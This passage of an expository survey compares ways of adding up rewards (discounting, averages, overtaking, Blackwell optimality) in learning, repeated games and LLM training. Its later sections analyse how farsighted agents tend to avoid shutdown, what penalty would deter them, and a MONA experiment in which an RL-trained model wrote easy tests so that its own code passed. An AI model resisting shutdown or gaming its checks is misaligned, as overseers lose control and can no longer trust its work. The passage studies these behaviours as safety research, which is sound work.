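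When an opponent may choose the rewards, no agent can make its discounted regret vanish, because it has to make its first choices without evidence and their weight never shrinks. The best it can do is find the smallest regret it can guarantee. Kamble, Loiseau and Walrand (2016), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Repeated Games with Vector Losses*, compute close approximations to this minimum. In some of their tests, a standard algorithm that gives more weight to advisers with good records had much more regret than necessary. (*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) uses "discounted regret" for a different measure, which gives recent rounds more weight than old ones.)

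Discounting can also change which choice is best. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem goes by the agent's last choice, so that leaving the $1,000 now brings $1 million at the next encounter. With γ = 0.99, leaving it is worthwhile only if the next encounter is at most 687 steps away. In the discussion below Finnveden's post, Kosoy accepts that an agent facing a longer gap should take both boxes. Abram Demski replies that a predictor able to analyse the agent's program could foresee that choice before the first encounter, so an agent that takes one box would do better even with the longer gap.

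Kosoy prefers to study what happens as γ approaches 1, instead of fixing γ and letting time go to infinity. If an agent cares mainly about the next thousand years, its success a million years from now hardly matters. Early mistakes still count for each γ, but the effect of any fixed number of them shrinks as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9999, for example, the first 100 problems carry only 1% of the weight.

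Overtaking is stricter, since an agent fails it by making a single mistake that it never makes up for. Suppose the agent must guess the same unknown bit in every problem and earns a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Whatever it guesses first is wrong for one of the two possible bits, and in that case its total reward stays at least 1 below that of a policy that always guesses correctly. A guarantee for learners would have to allow some loss and require only that the total loss stay bounded.

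Neither average decision theory nor the auction meets even this weaker requirement. With ε = 0.01, average decision theory may keep a policy that falls 100 behind the best one over 10,000 problems. The auction loses much less, about 3.5 over the first million problems in the earlier offer, but its loss grows without bound because the tests never end.

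## Opponents who respond to the agent

In a game, other players also collect rewards and choose their policies to increase them. The rewards an agent can get then depend on which sets of policies are stable. A set of policies is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player can do better under its own criterion by changing only its own policy. The criterion affects which threats deter a player, and therefore which sets of policies are stable.

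### Cooperation under threat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's reward, then the second's:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that they play forever and both use permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting in every later round. A player that keeps cooperating gets 2 per round. One that defects gets 3 once and then at most 1 per round. Under discounting, its normalised score is

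3(1 − γ) + γ = 3 − 2γ

This is at most 2 exactly when γ is at least 1/2. So if γ is the chance of another round, retaliation sustains cooperation only if that chance is at least 1/2. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a version of the game with the same threshold. Below that threshold, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

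Permanent retaliation also works under the other three criteria, but they give different results for shorter punishments. Suppose that after any defection both players defect for k rounds and then cooperate again. The defector gains 1 at once and loses 1 in each of the next k rounds.

| Punishment | Discounted sum | Long-run average | Overtaking | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | never deters | deters | fails | fails |
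| 2 rounds | deters if γ ≥ 0.618 | deters | deters | deters |
| Permanent | deters if γ ≥ 0.5 | deters | deters | deters |

With one round of punishment, a discounting agent gains 1 − γ by defecting once, which is positive for every γ below 1. Under the average criterion, defecting once gains nothing, and neither does defecting at every opportunity, since the rewards 3, 1, 3, 1, … average 2, the same as cooperating. Under overtaking, defecting once also ties with cooperating, but defecting repeatedly is strictly better because the agent's cumulative reward is ahead by 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

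All this requires that no one knows which round is last. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* point out that if the players know they will play exactly a million rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout. Both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Slight uncertainty about the opponent can restore cooperation. Suppose each player has a 1% chance of being a machine that can only follow permanent retaliation. With n rounds left, an ordinary player that follows this policy expects at least 0.01 × 2n + 0.99 × (n − 1), while defecting now earns at most n + 2. Cooperating is at least as good if n is 299 or more, so the players can cooperate for all but about the last 300 rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin prove a general version of this result.

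### Who punishes the punisher

Carrying out the threat is easy in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is the best reply to defection. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's games, punishing is expensive:

| | Second plays C | Second plays D |
|---|---|---|
| First plays C | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| First plays D | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A player can hold the other to 0 by playing D, but gets −2 per round while doing so. Suppose both players agree to play the action given by a public random signal, which is C with probability 3/4 and D otherwise. Each then has an expected reward of 1/2 per round. When the signal is D, a player can gain 1 by playing C instead. If the other player then holds it to 0 for three rounds, it loses 1.5 in expected reward, which is enough to deter it.

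But the other player may not want to carry out this punishment. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the policies are still an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories in which someone has broken the agreement. This rules out threats that a player would rather not carry out.

Under the long-run average, three rounds at −2 cost the punisher nothing, so the threat is credible. Under overtaking those rounds count, so a player that refuses to punish must face a punishment of its own. That one has to be longer, and whoever imposes it needs a still stronger reason. If we work out the shortest punishment that deters a refusal at each level, we get:

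| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 3 rounds | 17 | 87 | 437 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | 3 rounds | 18 | 187 | impossible |

Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion*, studied repeated games under overtaking. Fudenberg and Maskin describe Rubinstein's punishments as growing roughly like a geometric series. Under overtaking they can grow without limit. But with γ = 0.99, losing 1/2 per round forever lowers a player's discounted reward by only 50, while punishing someone for 187 rounds lowers it by about 170, so no threat can make the player carry out that punishment. With γ closer to 1, the same failure happens later.

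With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the problem by making both play D after any deviation and restarting the punishment if either refuses. One round of punishment is enough in this game. The deviator gains 1 and then gets −1 instead of 1/2. A player that refuses gets 0 for that round but must still go through the punishment before returning to 1/2 per round. With more players, the usual remedy is to give those who punish a slightly higher payoff afterwards.

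### The folk theorem under each criterion

These constructions prove versions of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the original result long before anyone published it. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest reward per round to which the others can hold it if it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player can always defect. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing outcomes of the game. The theorems describe which feasible combinations can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium:

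| Criterion | Combinations that players can sustain |
|---|---|
| Long-run average | Each player gets at least its minmax payoff |
| Overtaking | Each player gets strictly more than its minmax payoff |
| Discounted sum | Each gets strictly more, γ is close enough to 1, and there are two players or the payoffs can vary independently |
| Blackwell | A large set, but smaller than the discounted set in the limit |

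The average criterion sustains slightly more outcomes than overtaking because a player has to gain in infinitely many rounds to improve its average. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates in every other round. The first player's rewards are 2, 0, 2, 0, …, which average 1. If it switches to defecting in a round when the second player cooperates, it gets 3 and then 1 forever. Its average is still 1, so it gains nothing by switching under the average criterion. But its total reward is ahead by 1, 2, 1, 2, …, so it switches under overtaking.

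None of the theorems implies that the players will cooperate. If the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates in 60% of rounds, their payoffs are 1.2 and 2.4 respectively. This unequal arrangement is stable under every criterion if the players are patient enough, and so is permanent defection. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly prove that their bounded learners can converge to any combination of this kind.

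The condition that payoffs can vary independently is necessary. In an example by Fudenberg and Maskin, three players each choose one of two options, and all of them get 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Without discounting, an equilibrium can therefore give the players an average payoff of, say, 0.1. With discounting, every equilibrium gives them at least 1/4, however close γ is to 1. Whatever probabilities the players use, at least two of them each choose the same option with probability at least 1/2, so the remaining player can choose it too and get at least 1/4 in that round. If w is the worst equilibrium payoff, then w must be at least (1 − γ)/4 + γw, which gives w ≥ 1/4. The players can't punish one player more than the others, because all three always get the same payoff.

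*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies policies that remain an equilibrium for every γ close enough to 1. Permanent retaliation meets this condition in the prisoner's dilemma. The condition is harder to meet in games where the punishers have to randomise. A player randomises willingly only if its options are equally good, so the players must adjust later rewards to make up for any difference. An adjustment that balances the options at one γ generally fails at another. The condition becomes more restrictive as players get worse information about what the others did.

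The criteria also differ when groups of players can deviate together. *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* considers equilibria in which no group can gain by changing its members' strategies jointly. Requiring threats to be credible can change which payoffs are possible in such equilibria under the overtaking criterion, but not under the average criterion.

### The Big Match

In a game of pure conflict, the criterion can determine whether a simple policy earns anything at all. The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives the agent's rewards, which the opponent tries to keep low:

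| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
| Agent continues | 0 in this round | 1 in this round |

The agent and the opponent choose at the same time. The agent wants to stop in a round when the opponent plays left. The opponent can play right to make stopping dangerous, but the agent then earns 1 in each round it continues.

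Let v be the best normalised discounted score that the agent can guarantee, and suppose it stops with probability p in each round. Its score is

p + (1 − p)γv if the opponent plays left now

(1 − p)(1 − γ + γv) if the opponent plays right now

The agent does best to make these equal, so that it doesn't matter what the opponent does. This requires p = (1 − p)(1 − γ), which gives

p = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

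Putting this back into either expression gives v = 1/2. The agent can't guarantee more, because an opponent that tosses a fair coin every round holds every policy to 1/2.

With γ = 0.99, the agent stops with probability about 0.0099 in each round. As γ approaches 1, this probability falls to zero, and the limiting policy never stops. The agent then earns nothing against an opponent that always plays left. Keeping γ at 0.99 also fails in the long run. If the opponent always plays right, the agent collects a reward of 1 per round for 100 rounds on average, then stops and gets nothing, so its average reward over 10,000 rounds is about 0.01.

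Blackwell's theorem doesn't extend to games. A Blackwell optimal policy would have to secure 1/2 for every γ above some threshold, but no policy can do this for even two values of γ. If the opponent plays left or right in the first round and tosses a fair coin afterwards, the agent can get at least 1/2 against both first moves only by stopping in the first round with probability exactly (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is different for each γ.

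If the agent knows when the game will end, it can use the date to guarantee an average of 1/2 by stopping with probability 1/(k + 1) when k rounds remain. If the game has no known end, any timetable for stopping fails. The probability that the agent will stop at some point after round N shrinks to zero as N grows, so the opponent can play right until that probability is negligible and then play left forever, leaving the agent with almost nothing. The date was enough on the ladder because there was no opponent to exploit the agent's timetable.

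### Letting the record decide

In 1968, Blackwell and Ferguson found a policy that comes close to 1/2 by responding to the opponent's past choices. The agent keeps a counter c that starts at some whole number M, goes up by 1 when the opponent plays right, and goes down by 1 when the opponent plays left. In each round, the agent stops with probability 1/(c + 1)².

If the opponent has mostly played right, the agent has been earning rewards and has little reason to risk stopping. Stopping is more attractive if the opponent has mostly played left, although the agent has earned little so far. With M = 9, the agent stops with probability 1/100 at the start, 1/400 if c rises to 19, 1/25 if c falls to 4, and 1 if c falls to 0.

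To see why this works, count the position as worth 1/2 per round while the agent continues, 1 if it stops on left and 0 if it stops on right. From counter c, the policy guarantees an expected worth of at least c/(2(c + 1)) at every later round. With c = 9 this is 0.45. If the opponent plays left, the agent stops with probability 0.01 and gets 1. Otherwise c falls to 8, where the guarantee is 4/9:

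0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 4/9 = 0.45

If the opponent plays right, the agent stops with probability 0.01 and gets 0. Otherwise c rises to 10, where the guarantee is 5/11:

0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 5/11 = 0.45

The same balance holds for every c above zero, so the opponent can't lower the guarantee with either move.

Counting 1/2 per round before stopping is nearly right, because c never falls below zero. The opponent has therefore played left at most M more times than right, and the agent has earned at least (n − M)/2 in the first n rounds. Putting the two parts together, Renault shows that over T rounds the agent's expected average is at least

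M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T)

With M = 99, this is at least 0.49 in every game of 9,900 rounds or more. A larger M brings the long-run guarantee closer to 1/2 but requires more rounds to reach it, and no M gives exactly 1/2.

Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, point out that this seems to violate the principle of ignoring sunk costs. Until the agent stops, the game ahead is the same whatever happened earlier, so it seems the past shouldn't affect the agent's choice.

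This argument fails for the policy with the counter. If c has fallen to 1, the policy guarantees only 1/4 from then on, and the agent could apparently do better by resetting c to 9. But an agent that always reset its counter would stop with probability 1/100 in every round, and an opponent that always played right would hold the agent to zero. The agent therefore keeps its original guarantee only if it sticks to its plan even when resetting the counter looks better.

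### The Mertens–Neyman theorem

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in the early 1980s that the same kind of guarantee exists in every two-player game of pure conflict with finitely many states and actions. Each such game has a value v. For any ε > 0, the agent has a single policy that guarantees at least v − ε for the average in every sufficiently long game, for the limit inferior of the average, and under discounting for every γ close enough to 1. The opponent has a policy that holds the agent to at most v + ε in the same way.

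Their policy acts in each round as if the agent were discounting, but with a discount factor γ that depends on its record. The agent keeps a running total of how far its rewards have exceeded or fallen short of what it expected, plus a small bonus in each round. The higher the total, the closer γ is to 1. Blackwell and Ferguson's policy fits this pattern. It stops with the same probability as a discounter whose γ is about 0.9999 when c = 99, about 0.99 when c = 9, and 2/3 when c = 1.

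The proof relies on an earlier result by Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg, which shows that the discounted value changes smoothly enough as γ approaches 1. In an MDP, this value is a ratio of polynomials. In a game it may also involve roots. Renault gives an example in which the value is

1/(1 + √(1 − γ))

It tends to 1 slowly, reaching only 0.909 at γ = 0.99 and 0.990 at γ = 0.9999. A discount factor that gives a close approximation with one agent may therefore give a poor one when there is an opponent.

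Some games don't need such an elaborate policy. According to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025), stationary policies are enough for a near-optimal average in games where players know each other's moves before choosing, as in chess, and in games where play can't get permanently stuck in one part of the state space.

### How much the agent has to remember

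The counter in the Big Match and the running total in Mertens and Neyman's policy can both take more and more values as the game goes on. *The Big Match in Small Space* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký, 2016) reduced the memory needed in the Big Match and similar games to log log T bits after T rounds, up to a constant factor.

*The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* then showed that an agent that knows the date needs only two memory states. Its policy divides the game into longer and longer periods and tests in each whether the opponent is playing left too often. A policy that uses only the date, or only a fixed number of memory states, can't guarantee more than the lowest reward. *Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2021) extended the result to all games with a single state that the players can leave, using the date and three memory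 states.

These policies save memory by updating it at random and hiding it from the opponent. An agent that runs on a computer may have trouble keeping its memory secret, because an opponent with access to any backup can read it. The 2025 paper therefore studies public memory, which the opponent can see. It proves that in every game covered by Mertens and Neyman's theorem, the agent can get within ε of the value without a clock, using a number of memory states that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

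The agent needs fewer states because it keeps an approximate total instead of an exact one. It stores the total as a level, with each level standing for a total a fixed percentage larger than the one below. The agent occasionally moves up or down one level instead of adding each small gain or loss, and the chance of a move is set so that the total changes by the right amount on average. For a margin of 0.1, the proof bounds the number of states at about 5,000 after a million rounds and about 5,800 after ten million.

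The number of public states has to keep growing. Hansen and colleagues also prove that any fixed number is worthless in the Big Match, even with a clock. It is still unknown whether a fixed number of private states is enough in every such game.

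## What the choice implies for an agent's objective

An agent's objective includes how it adds up rewards as well as the rewards themselves, and both affect what it should do. Suppose it can have either a single reward of 3 or the rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4 in turn, with nothing afterwards in either case. With γ = 0.5, the second option has an unnormalised score of 2, so the agent takes the 3. With γ = 0.9, the second option scores about 4.02, so the agent takes that instead. The second option is also better under the overtaking and Blackwell criteria, while the two are equal under the long-run average.

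In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences over behaviour that it helps to express, and those preferences depend on how the designer combines the rewards.

### Which goals a reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of some reward signal. Whether this is true depends on what can determine the reward and how the agent discounts it.

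Some goals can't be expressed under any of the four criteria by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent alternates between states X and Y whatever it does, and chooses action 1 or action 2 in each. Its designer wants it to take different actions in the two states and doesn't mind which action it takes in which state. With such a reward, a stationary policy's score is the sum of a part earned in X and a part earned in Y. The two acceptable policies together include each of the four combinations of state and action once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies' scores have the same sum as the unacceptable policies' scores. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

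*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses a problem of this kind and cites later work that solves it by enlarging the state. For example, if the state includes the agent's last action, a reward of 1 for choosing a different action is enough.

Other goals need a different kind of discounting. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back. Its designer values staying on the high path forever at 50, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100. To complete the example, suppose that jumping down to the low path as fast as possible is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one, and that taking one step along the current path before jumping lowers either value by 10.

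With a fixed γ, the value of a plan is its first reward plus γ times the value of the rest. A step along the middle path must therefore have a reward of 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path a reward of 60 − 70γ. Walking forever is then worth

(70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ) on the middle path

(60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ) on the high path

At γ = 0.9, the middle path scores −20 and the high path scores −30. For every γ below 1, the middle path scores exactly 10 more than the high path, although the designer put it 50 below.

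The designer's values do fit if the discount factor can depend on the state and action. A step along the high path could have a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a step along the middle path a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875. Pitis derives this form of discounting from seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and a fifth makes the agent ignore differences between policies that never affect what happens. The sixth requires that what the agent plans to do after an action is still what it prefers once it has taken that action.

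The seventh axiom, horizon continuity, concerns an agent that follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. As n grows, the value of doing this must approach the value of following the first policy forever. The long-run average fails this condition because the first n steps don't affect it. The earlier goal of pressing a button once also fails, because its value drops to 0 only if the agent waits forever.

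The discount factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the weight on later rewards approaches zero in the long run. Earlier economists ruled this out by imagining the same step repeated forever. Pitis replies that some steps can't repeat, just as a chess player can't keep making the same opening pawn move.

A designer can still use a fixed discount factor if the agent will find the best policy. Let U(s, a) be the true value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let U(s′) be the best value from the next state. Pitis shows that the reward

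U(s, a) − γ × expected U(s′)

makes the best policy optimal for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1. But the designer has to know these long-run values already, and the reward may rank worse policies in the wrong order. On the cliff, an agent trained this way that compared only staying high with staying in the middle would choose the middle. This is a serious weakness, since agents in complex problems rarely find the best policy.

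### Overtaking as a hidden assumption

Bowling and colleagues start from an agent's preferences over finite histories and gambles among them. They assume the four axioms of expected utility: the agent can compare any two options, its preferences are transitive, mixing both options with the same third one doesn't change their order, and its preferences don't jump as probabilities change. Under their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

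Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they can be expressed by a reward and a discount factor for each step. Unlike Pitis's result, this theorem allows a discount factor of 1 at every step, which gives the undiscounted total reward.

To go from finite histories to policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected score so far is never lower. Without discounting, this is von Weizsäcker's version of overtaking. They show that it favours the policy with the higher average and, if the averages are equal, the one with the higher bias.

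The assumption also has overtaking's main weakness, since it can't rank A and B in the earlier alternating MDP. The axiom that the agent can compare any two options doesn't help, because it applies only to finite histories. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions are possible, and Abel and Ho call this one "just one choice". A designer therefore can't use the theorem to choose a criterion, since it assumes one at the start.

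### Goals that break the axioms

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes a reward function forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms. That excludes goals with values that the designer can't compare. Limits on risk can break the axioms too. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety margin at zero or above:

| Route | Earnings | Safety margin |
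|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The designer prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But tossing a coin between B and C earns 1 on average with a margin of 0, which is allowed, while tossing a coin between A and C earns only 1/2. Mixing each route with C therefore reverses the designer's preference, which breaks the third axiom of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that rewards with hard limits don't always fit the hypothesis.

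Penalizing variance causes a different problem, because the best choice may depend on rewards the agent has already received. In another of their examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is exactly 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the second policy, but the agent must remember its first reward to follow it. Including that reward in the state solves the problem.

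*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies more generally which multi-objective or risk-sensitive tasks a reward on single steps can express. A designer can use such results to check whether a goal needs a richer state or a separate constraint before tuning γ.

### Shorter answers from a language model

The choice of criterion already matters in practice for training language models. A model that reasons before answering writes out its reasoning in tokens (words or parts of words), each of which takes time and computing power to produce. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* treats each token as a step and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct. Discounting that reward makes shorter correct answers score higher than longer ones, whereas without discounting they would all score the same.

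Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability p, and its correct answers have an average length of L tokens. For γ close to 1, its discounted score is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

and the error shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)². As γ approaches 1, the length term becomes negligible, so the policy with the higher p always wins in the end. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L wins. A Blackwell optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. The length of wrong answers doesn't matter, since they score 0 anyway.

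A lower γ can favour brevity over accuracy. Suppose one policy gets 91% of questions right using 218 tokens per question, and another gets 90% right using 170. The more accurate policy scores higher only if γ⁴⁸ is above 90/91, which requires γ above about 0.99977. At γ = 0.999, the agent would give up one percentage point of accuracy to save 48 tokens per question.

The researchers trained four models with and without discounting. They tested the two smaller ones on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on the harder MATH set. They trained the two larger ones on a separate collection and tested them on four other sets of maths problems. The table gives the share of first answers that were correct and the mean length of all answers:

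| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 | −22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 | −37% |
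| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 | −43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 | −16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 | −14% |

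Answers became shorter in every case, and the largest fall in accuracy was 1.2 points. The rises in accuracy are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so Phi-4's gain there is fewer than two questions. The GSM8K and MATH results are more reliable because they average over three training runs per model. All four models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the reduction in length may differ for the long reasoning of newer systems.

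To choose γ, the researchers took the discounted runs that at least matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy and reported the one with the shortest answers. When they varied γ for another model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could make it less accurate. They recommend lowering γ until training accuracy starts to fall. They also derive a value of γ that is certain to be high enough, but it depends on the number of possible token sequences, which puts it far too close to 1 to be useful.

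The discount factor γ was applied only to the reward for correctness, and only reasoning tokens counted toward the discount. Discounting the whole response on GSM8K lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

### Farsighted agents and the off switch

How far ahead an agent looks can also affect whether it lets people switch it off. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms. From the corridor, it chooses one room and stays there forever. Each of the 11 states (shutdown, the corridor and the nine rooms) has its own reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which the agent receives at every step it is there.

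The corridor's reward is 0.5 on average, and the best room's is 0.9. Entering the corridor therefore has an average normalised score of 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.9γ, or 0.5 + 0.4γ. Since the shutdown reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that shutting down is best is

0.5 − 0.4γ

The chance that the agent chooses shutdown is 50% for γ = 0, 14% for γ = 0.9 and 10.4% for γ = 0.99. Under the average, overtaking and Blackwell criteria it is 10%, because only the ten possible final states matter. A more farsighted agent is more likely to avoid shutdown here because it gives more weight to the choice of rooms.

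*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind without assuming random draws. It considers the ways to shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states of a finite MDP. "Most" reward functions favour one outcome over another if, for any reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first outcome as favour the second. The main theorem covers policies that maximise average reward. Roughly, if one set of possible long-run behaviours includes a relabelled copy of another, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set.

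Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so it allows only one long-run behaviour. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid it if the agent could end up in several other states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. As a result, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most don't resemble the game's own scoring.

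Turner and colleagues also prove results that hold for every γ, but these require the options to match more closely, including in what happens along the way. They conjecture, but don't prove, that for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random.

The criterion also determines whether a penalty can deter an agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose resisting incurs a one-time penalty and then earns the agent 1 more per step than being off. With γ = 0.99, the later gains are worth 99 in total, so a penalty of 100 deters the agent. With γ = 0.9999, the penalty has to be about 10,000. Under the average, overtaking and Blackwell criteria, no finite one-time penalty works, because the gain lasts forever. A penalty of more than 1 at every later step works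 under all four criteria.

### How much the power-seeking results predict

Critics accept the theorems but question what they imply about real agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity, the outcome people fear. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose formal work also finds that very intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Preferring to have options also doesn't mean preferring to make them as secure as possible.

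Thorstad's second objection is to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the agent could otherwise end up in one of nine rooms, a best state picked at random will be in Dreamland 10 times out of 11. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to go there. Either designers can solve the problem this way, or a sensible agent would see that all the Dreamland states are alike, and counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

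Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its own values, not shuffled versions of them. If it values shutdown most, it shuts down. This is a strong objection to using the counts as probabilities, because training doesn't produce goals by shuffling rewards. But it doesn't affect the comparison between criteria for an agent with known rewards. If the reward per step is 0.5 for shutdown, 0 in the corridor and 1 in the best room, an agent avoids shutdown when γ is above 0.5 and chooses it when γ is below 0.5.

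Later work tries to get closer to trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the analysis from optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by Krakovna and Kramár that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It adds that whether leading AI systems treat shutdown as a cost is still unresolved, and that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise their reward. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the original idea, but concludes that it is more likely to predict the behaviour of agents that have a chance of gaining almost absolute power.

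### Limiting the horizon on purpose

If a long horizon gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown, a designer could make the horizon short. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed this in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their agent maximises only its reward in the current episode. During each episode, a human operator sits with it in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. Anything the agent causes outside the room therefore happens too late to affect that reward, so the agent has no reason to seek power there.

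The agent still has to learn that outside events don't affect its current reward. Its prior favours models of the world that use little memory, and the proof assumes that models in which outside events do affect current reward need more memory than accurate ones. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so the agent may still make mistakes early on. The main drawback is that the agent has no reason to work towards results that come after the episode, so people have to plan and carry out longer projects themselves.

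The 2025 Google DeepMind paper *MONA* ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval") proposes a way to reduce this drawback. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. This resembles Pitis's reward with γ = 0, which is the long-run value of each action, except that the overseer has to estimate that value.

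In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests because they raised its later reward. MONA gave the model no credit for that later reward when it wrote the tests, and the model didn't learn to do this. This is direct evidence that a short horizon can prevent multi-step cheating, though only in small, controlled tasks.

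The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The agent can plan only as well as its overseer can judge, so it may miss a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why the first step is useful. A short horizon also doesn't make an agent favor shutting down. In the corridor example, even an agent with γ = 0 enters the corridor half the time, because the corridor's own reward is higher.

### What to assume and what to test

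A designer can't run an agent forever to check an objective, but shorter tests can reveal many likely failures. One test is to train an agent with one discount factor and score it with a higher one. Denis proposes scoring a Blackwell optimal policy the same way, and calls the difference between the two scores "Blackwell regret". This comparison requires a problem small enough to solve exactly. In larger problems, the designer can train agents with several discount factors and compare them over runs as long as the intended use.

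| Criterion | What the designer must assume | Which failure to test for |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | γ matches the real chance of continuing, or the longest delay that matters is known | The agent turns down a large gain because it comes too late, or stops exploring too soon |
| Long-run average | The agent will run much longer than any temporary loss lasts, and can recover from mistakes | It wastes a long time at the start, or ignores a one-time penalty |
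| Overtaking | The agent will stop late enough for lasting leads to count, and a best policy exists | It has to choose between unranked policies, or keeps postponing a growing prize |
| Blackwell optimality | There are finitely many states and actions, and the model is accurate enough to identify ties | It gives up large rewards to avoid a tiny risk, or a slight change in the rewards reverses its choice |
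| Short episodes with approval | The overseer can judge the long-term value of each step | It cheats within one episode, or misses good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise |
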